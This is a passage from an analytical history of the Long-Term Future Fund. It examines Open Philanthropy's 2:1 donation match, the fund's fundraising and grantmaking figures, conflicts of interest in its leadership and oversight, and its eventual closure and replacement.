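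The match replaced fixed grants, which can cancel out other people's donations. Suppose Open Philanthropy thinks the LTFF should have $6 million. If other donors give $2 million, Open Philanthropy contributes $4 million, and if they give $3 million, it contributes $3 million. The LTFF has $6 million either way, so the donors' extra $1 million in effect funds whatever Open Philanthropy does with the money it saved. Open Philanthropy could make this adjustment when it set the size of a new grant, but not after it had paid one.

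Under the match, an extra $1 million from donors brings the fund $3 million until Open Philanthropy reaches its cap. After that, donations still add their full value but are no longer matched. Donors who preferred the LTFF's judgement to Open Philanthropy's could therefore support the fund with more confidence.

A tripled donation does not necessarily do three times as much good. Zabel said the matching money would otherwise probably go to other longtermist grants. On the LTFF's Manifund page, Zhang was reasonably confident that the fund would not get the money without public donations, but he told donors to be less excited about the match the more highly they rated Open Philanthropy's other grants. Let *v* be the value of a dollar spent on those other grants, compared with a dollar at the LTFF. A $1 donation moves $3 into the LTFF and takes $2 away from the other grants, so its net value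 is:

3 − 2*v*

If the two uses are equally good, *v* is 1 and the donation is worth $1, the same as without a match. If Open Philanthropy's other grants are half as good, the donation is worth $2. If they are one and a half times as good, it is worth nothing.

Michael St Jules, commenting on Linch and calebp's post, wondered if the match was really an exit grant. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist work, and he thought it plausible that the two funds no longer met it. Parikh took the match and the earlier grants as some evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the funds more than its alternatives. Zabel's account is compatible with a milder version of St Jules's view, since she wanted to reserve Open Philanthropy's support for the projects it thought best.

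The offer also required the funds to keep operating in broadly the same way as before, which gave Open Philanthropy some protection against paying for a very different fund. This condition conflicted somewhat with Parikh's hope of pursuing activities that Open Philanthropy considered less promising, because the funds could have lost the match if they changed too much.

### How much the LTFF needed to raise

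The LTFF had $992,870 in reserves on 3 July 2023, about enough for one month at its recent rate of spending. It wanted to keep spending $1 million a month, or $6 million over the six months of the match. Parikh expected $720,000 in donations without any special effort. Open Philanthropy's $1.44 million would bring the total to $2.16 million, leaving a gap of $3.84 million. Because Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every dollar donated, he divided the gap by three and asked for about $1.27 million in additional donations.

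This calculation left out the cap. Open Philanthropy would reach its $3.5 million limit once donors had given $1.75 million, bringing the total to $5.25 million. To spend $6 million, the LTFF needed another $750,000 in unmatched donations. Donors would then have to give $2.5 million in all, $1.78 million more than Parikh expected. If they had given exactly what he asked for, the fund would have been about $500,000 short.

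Linch and calebp corrected this four weeks later. They also added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of operating costs and proposed that donors start covering that share.

| LTFF, six months | EA Funds' announcement | Announcement with the cap applied | Linch and calebp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target | $6.0M | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Donations expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| Additional donations requested or needed | $1.27M | $1.78M | $2.0M |
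| Most that Open Philanthropy would add | $3.5M | $3.5M | $3.5M |
| Resulting total | $5.49M | $6.0M | $6.2M |

The mistake did not affect the EAIF. Parikh expected it to receive $402,000 and asked for another $1.2 million, a total below the $1.75 million that would exhaust its match.

### Open Philanthropy's larger share

A 2:1 match means Open Philanthropy supplies two-thirds of the matched money. For the EAIF, this was less than the 84 percent in 2022, but for the LTFF it was considerably more than 40 or 45 percent. Even if the LTFF had met its $6.2 million target, which included unmatched donations, 56 percent would have come from Open Philanthropy. To lower that share to 40 percent if Open Philanthropy paid the full match, other donors would have had to give $5.25 million, nearly twice what the fund was asking them for.

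The match reduced the LTFF's dependence on Open Philanthropy's opinion, which was Zabel's stated goal, but not its dependence on Open Philanthropy's money while the match lasted. With a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy decided how much the fund should have. Under the match, it set the rate, the limit and the conditions, and other donors decided how much of the money to release. If a donor lost confidence in the LTFF and withheld $10,000, the fund would lose $30,000, including the match.

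This arrangement could lead to financial independence only if the fund used the six months to find donors who would stay. Parikh estimated that EA Funds had spent roughly 100 times as much effort on evaluating grants as on fundraising, and expected it would now have to raise money much more actively. He guessed that $100 given in late August was as useful to the funds as $350 given six months later, after the match had ended. The match gave donors a strong reason to give early, but once it ended, the LTFF would need three times as much from them to raise the same total.

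Operating costs were harder to separate. Two days after the announcement, Parikh was not sure who would pay them, and suggested separate fundraising, charges to the individual funds, or a small group of private donors. Open Philanthropy continued to help with these costs. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) lists grants of $5,026,513 for operating expenses and regranting through the two funds, but does not show whether they included the match. Open Philanthropy's *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) lists another $602,000 for operating expenses. EA Funds also planned for Open Philanthropy to provide the initial funding for a new programme on information security.

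### What donors gave

By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. The EAIF had raised about $500,000, or $1.5 million with the match. Zhang no longer considered either fund severely short of money, but the LTFF could still spend only about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target.

On 21 December Zhang announced that donors had filled the LTFF's match, with more than a month left. They had therefore given at least $1.75 million in eligible donations, well over twice what Parikh had expected without a campaign. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund could lower its bar for grants again. But it did not return to its target rate of spending. Over the 11 months covered by the report, it paid out $5.36 million, an average of about $490,000 a month.

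The EAIF did much worse. By the same date in December, donors had unlocked only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million in matching money. That took about $650,000 in donations, not much more than the fund had raised by September. About $2 million in matching money was still available with three weeks left in January, according to *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* (Barnes, Linch and calebp, 2024). The EAIF had relied on Open Philanthropy for a much larger share of its budget than the LTFF had, and it also had more trouble persuading other donors to give.

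## The change of chair and how independent the fund became

The donation match dealt with the LTFF's money, but whether outsiders could see that the fund was independent also depended on its staff and oversight. Independent judgement is harder for outsiders to verify, because a chair who ignores her employer's preferences may approve many of the same grants as one who follows them. Donors who see only a list of grants cannot tell which kind of chair they have, but they do not need to if the chair's employer has no stake in the fund.

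In the fund's report on its grants up to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues included a note above Bergal's write-ups saying that the views were hers and not Open Philanthropy's, though readers had to take her word for that. She also warned applicants not to treat an LTFF grant or rejection as a sign of their chances at Open Philanthropy.

### The measures of August 2023

Max Daniel was to step down as chair of the EAIF on 2 August, the day of the announcement, and Bergal was to step down as chair of the LTFF in October. EA Funds also wrote that it was unlikely to let Open Philanthropy employees chair its funds in future, but that this was not a strong commitment. It did not mention ordinary fund managers, so an Open Philanthropy employee could presumably still join the LTFF and evaluate applications.

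Parikh would also stop meeting with Claire Zabel and instead meet with an EV board member who did not work at Open Philanthropy. Zabel stayed on the board of EV UK, so she still shared in its authority over EA Funds.

Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation, which counts against the suspicion that the donor wanted to keep control of the fund. Open Philanthropy also stood to benefit, since one stated aim was to reduce the risk that either organisation's actions would harm the other. The announcement did not specify the harm, but it presumably included damage to reputation. Open Philanthropy would have found it hard to distance itself from a controversial LTFF grant while its employee chaired the fund.

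Parikh expected trouble replacing the two chairs. Few people had grantmaking experience, good candidates usually had other valuable work, and some worried that a close association with effective altruism would limit their careers.

### The search for Bergal's successor

The Long-Term Future Fund advertised for a new chair in October 2023, with a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. It strongly preferred someone full-time, but would consider someone who could work about 20 hours a week and treat the fund as their main professional responsibility. That condition would have excluded anyone who, like Bergal, had their main job at another organization. The fund planned to interview about 30 candidates, give them paid test tasks, and appoint one for a three-month trial. On 21 November it reported that it had assessed the first batch of applications but had not finished hiring.

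The fund never filled the post, and by June 2024 it had stopped considering new applications. Zhang and colleagues called the advertisement "mostly a historical curiosity". Their report covering May 2023 to March 2024 names Parikh as fund chair in one place and as interim chair in another. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote in their progress report *Building sustainable momentum* that the LTFF would remain in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time chair. The fund closed later that year without one.

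The exact date of Bergal's departure is less clear. She planned to leave by the end of October 2023, possibly earlier. Parikh had taken over by 12 June 2024, when the fund published the report naming him as chair.

Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, also became chair of the EAIF, according to Harri in *Brief updates on EAIF*. Neither fund still had a chair from Open Philanthropy, so EA Funds had done what it promised about staff. But Parikh now held posts that could have served as checks on one another. Under Vollmer's 2022 policy, a chair with a conflict of interest had to turn to the executive director and, for example, another fund's chair. While Parikh chaired the LTFF, he was also the head of EA Funds and, for at least some of the time, probably the EAIF's chair. If he had a conflict, he would have had to ask someone from another fund or from outside EA Funds.

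### Why the fund made fewer grants

The LTFF recommended much less money after the separation than before it, and rejected a larger share of applicants.

| LTFF grantmaking | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of period | 16 months | 11 months |
| Total recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| Recommended per month | $0.81M | $0.57M |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
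| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Share accepted, leaving out desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

Desk rejections are applications that a fund turns down without a full evaluation. The totals exaggerate the decline because the second period is shorter. Monthly recommended funding fell by about 30 percent, and the acceptance rate fell by almost half. The average grant paid stayed at roughly $37,000 to $38,000. The acceptance rate for the second period covers 825 applications, or 75 a month, compared with an average of 69 a month in 2022, so a lack of applicants did not cause the decline either.

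The separation cannot account for the whole decline, because the LTFF began raising its standard for grants in late 2022, after FTX collapsed. Most of the first period came before then, when money was easier to find. The second period also began three months before the announcement. Zhang and colleagues attributed later increases in the standard to the LTFF's own shortage of cash, and thought the standard had peaked around September 2023. In August the fund had paused about 40 percent of the grants that met its standard, starting with the lowest-ranked, because it did not know how much money it would have.

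The separation probably added to this uncertainty, since Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on what other people gave. But once donors had filled the match, the fund lowered its standard to about where it had been in early 2023. If the change of chair had been the main reason for the stricter standard, more donations would not have reversed it.

The managers also raised their standard for research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models function internally. They did this for reasons unrelated to Open Philanthropy, because other organisations had begun to fund and hire for that research.

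### Open Philanthropy's money after the match

By April 2025 Open Philanthropy was no longer paying for the LTFF's grants. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar wrote that Open Philanthropy supported EA Funds' operations but not its grantmaking, and that they did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. This was a large change from 2022, and donors could check it against Open Philanthropy's published grants.

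The LTFF did not replace this money, and it shrank. A commenter on the advertisement for a chair later asked whether the fund had made only $750,000 of grants in 2025, as its website seemed to show. If that figure is right, the LTFF gave away less in all of 2025 than in an average month in the spring of 2023. It still had about $3.7 million when it closed, so by the end it probably lacked people more than money.

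The Animal Welfare Fund, another of the four funds, did much better under a full-time chair. According to Zach and Oscar, it raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This suggests that failing to hire a full-time chair hurt the LTFF, but the two funds have different donors and work in different fields, so the comparison does not prove that hiring one would have rescued it.

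EA Funds still relied on Open Philanthropy for operating costs. Caleb and colleagues wanted other donors to pay a larger share and had some success, mainly with the Animal Welfare Fund. The LTFF's donors could choose which fund's grants to support, but Open Philanthropy helped pay for the staff and systems used to make those grants.

### Who oversaw EA Funds

Zabel resigned from the board of EV UK on 28 March 2024. The separation was not clearly the reason, because Effective Ventures said she had wanted to leave about a year earlier and had stayed to help the charity through a difficult period. Eli Rose, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, was chosen to fill one of the vacancies and moved over from the board of EV's American charity.

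Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) disclosed that Zabel and Rose both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about funding the charity's projects. The following year's accounts, *Effective Ventures Foundation*, still listed Rose as one of the charity's three trustees. An Open Philanthropy employee therefore remained on the board with authority over EA Funds, although Bergal and Daniel had left their posts partly to avoid this kind of overlap.

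In 2023 a commenter on an Effective Ventures board update pointed out that all four trustees of the American charity were current or former Open Philanthropy staff, and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare". In February 2024 Anna Weldon, then Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined the charity's board.

EV UK kept a register of conflicts and asked trustees to declare any at the start of each board meeting. These measures could protect individual decisions, but they did little to make the board look independent to outsiders. Open Philanthropy was also by far EV UK's most important donor, giving it £14.4 million in the year to June 2024, about 45 percent of its income. Those grants supported many projects besides EA Funds.

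### The merger with CEA

In November 2023, EV UK's trustees decided to make all its projects independent or move them into other organisations, and eventually to close the charity. EA Funds was badly placed to survive alone because it had only two full-time employees and little operational expertise, yet it moved at least $10 million a year and made grants in many countries, each with its own rules. It chose to rejoin CEA, which it had left in 2020. They merged on 1 July 2025. Both were still part of EV then, because the move to independence had taken longer than planned.

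The merger gave the LTFF another overseer with ties to Open Philanthropy. Fund managers still recommended grants, but CEA now reviewed them for legal compliance and other risks, as EV had done. Open Philanthropy was a major supporter of CEA. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* (2024) recommended $8,951,781 for the organisation, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Spinout Costs* (2024) recommended another $460,000 towards the cost of leaving EV. Weldon had become CEA's chief operating officer by the time of the merger. CEA also advertised for a director of EA Funds who would report to its chief executive, Zach Robinson, also a former Open Philanthropy employee.

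A former employee doesn't owe Open Philanthropy the loyalty that Bergal owed it while she worked there. These links still made the fund's independence harder to see. Caleb and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy knew about the merger, and that they did not expect the organization to restrict grantmaking as a condition of its support.

They were more concerned about CEA's own interests. They wrote that grantmakers inside CEA might be biased towards it, and that they could not entirely eliminate this bias. For example, a project that competed with one of CEA's programmes might have to apply to a fund that CEA ran. They acknowledged some tension between the merger and their aim of diversifying funding, but thought a more stable organisation was worth it. To protect donors, CEA kept each fund's donations for that fund's grants, and EA Funds would not pay CEA's operating costs.

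### Whose judgement the grants reflected

The fund got a new chair when Bergal left, but most of its team stayed. The 2024 report has nine authors, seven of whom were already permanent or guest fund managers when she announced that she was leaving. The fund's decisions were therefore likely to change less than its formal ties to Open Philanthropy.

The advertisement was for a new chair willing to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. A commenter worried that this would keep funding decisions concentrated there just as EA Funds was trying to separate from Open Philanthropy. Parikh replied that EA Funds' other full-time staff and many fund managers worked in Berkeley, and that they found working in person very useful. He said he travelled regularly to Britain and Boston, which he thought helped a little, but he had no great solution. An independent chair from the same social and professional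 circles could still have shared many of Open Philanthropy's assumptions.

The LTFF could fund projects that divided its managers. For example, it considered a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a charity that maintains websites and other resources for people interested in AI safety. The manager leading the evaluation strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. The managers voted, and it passed. Zhang said the fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because the managers were more likely to find exceptional projects by following one person's enthusiasm. This approach leaves room for unusual choices, but it does not show that the managers chose differently from Open Philanthropy.

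The fund also became somewhat easier for outsiders to assess. Its managers wrote more about how they made decisions, including posts about projects they would narrowly reject. In the 11 months to March 2024, 13 grantees asked the fund to leave their grants out of its public reports, and 25 others asked it to withhold their names. Zhang suspected that some grantees just found it annoying to have their funding sources made public, and had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants, though at least one colleague disagreed.

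### The closure of the LTFF

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) originally planned to relaunch the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and advertised for someone to lead a "new version" with a new strategy and, by default, a new name. In April 2026, the new director of EA Funds wrote for CEA that the LTFF remained active while CEA looked for full-time leadership for its grants on global catastrophic risks.

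The existing managers then decided to step back. EA Funds announced that it would close the fund, because donors had trusted those particular people to spend their money. One of the managers, writing in a personal capacity, gave several reasons. When the LTFF began in 2017, few other funders supported AI safety. By 2026 many more did, and people were discussing how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The managers also thought their other work could do more good. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had recently started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders choose projects.

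The manager also doubted that more hours of evaluation were what AI safety funding most needed. Full-time grantmakers spend little time on research or running organisations, so they can struggle to form the deep views needed to back neglected ideas. The LTFF had tried to avoid this by using part-time managers who worked in the field. This reasoning is in tension with the fund's search for a full-time chair in 2023 and with CEA's belief that each fund needed full-time leadership. Part-time managers may know the field better, but the LTFF had found that relying on them made it slow and unreliable.

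CEA's legal and operational limits were another reason. Some of the grants the manager most wanted to make went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal or reputational risks for CEA. The manager had increasingly avoided considering projects CEA would find difficult to handle. This is the clearest account of outside pressure on the LTFF's judgement after 2023, and the pressure came from CEA, which housed the fund. The manager thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working within it.

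CEA replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. It accepts applications at any time and makes small grants to individuals and young organisations, as the LTFF did, but it focuses on powerful AI. The departing manager planned to advise the new fund. The fund can still make the difficult kinds of grant that the LTFF made, and CEA was working on easier ways to process them. EA Funds chose a new name so that donors would judge Lundin's team on its own record.

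The LTFF planned to give this new fund about $0.9 million and spend the other $2.8 million or so on existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Most of that $2.8 million would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and the LTFF's managers would make the final decisions on how to spend it. The round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Its other funders included Jaan Tallinn, several anonymous donors, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main funders of Open Philanthropy.

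On Lightcone Commons, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if the LTFF is giving away $2 million and Moskovitz $8 million, and only they want to support a $100,000 project, the LTFF pays $20,000 and Moskovitz pays $80,000. If Moskovitz does not want the project, the LTFF can still fund it alone. The LTFF can therefore still decide for itself what to support, but when it and Moskovitz agree on a project, its donors' money replaces some of his.

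Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the founder of the platform receiving much of the fund's remaining money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual 5 percent fee, worth up to about $140,000 on the LTFF's contribution. A commenter welcomed this but thought conflicts of interest in choosing grantees mattered more. They expected that in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. They considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.
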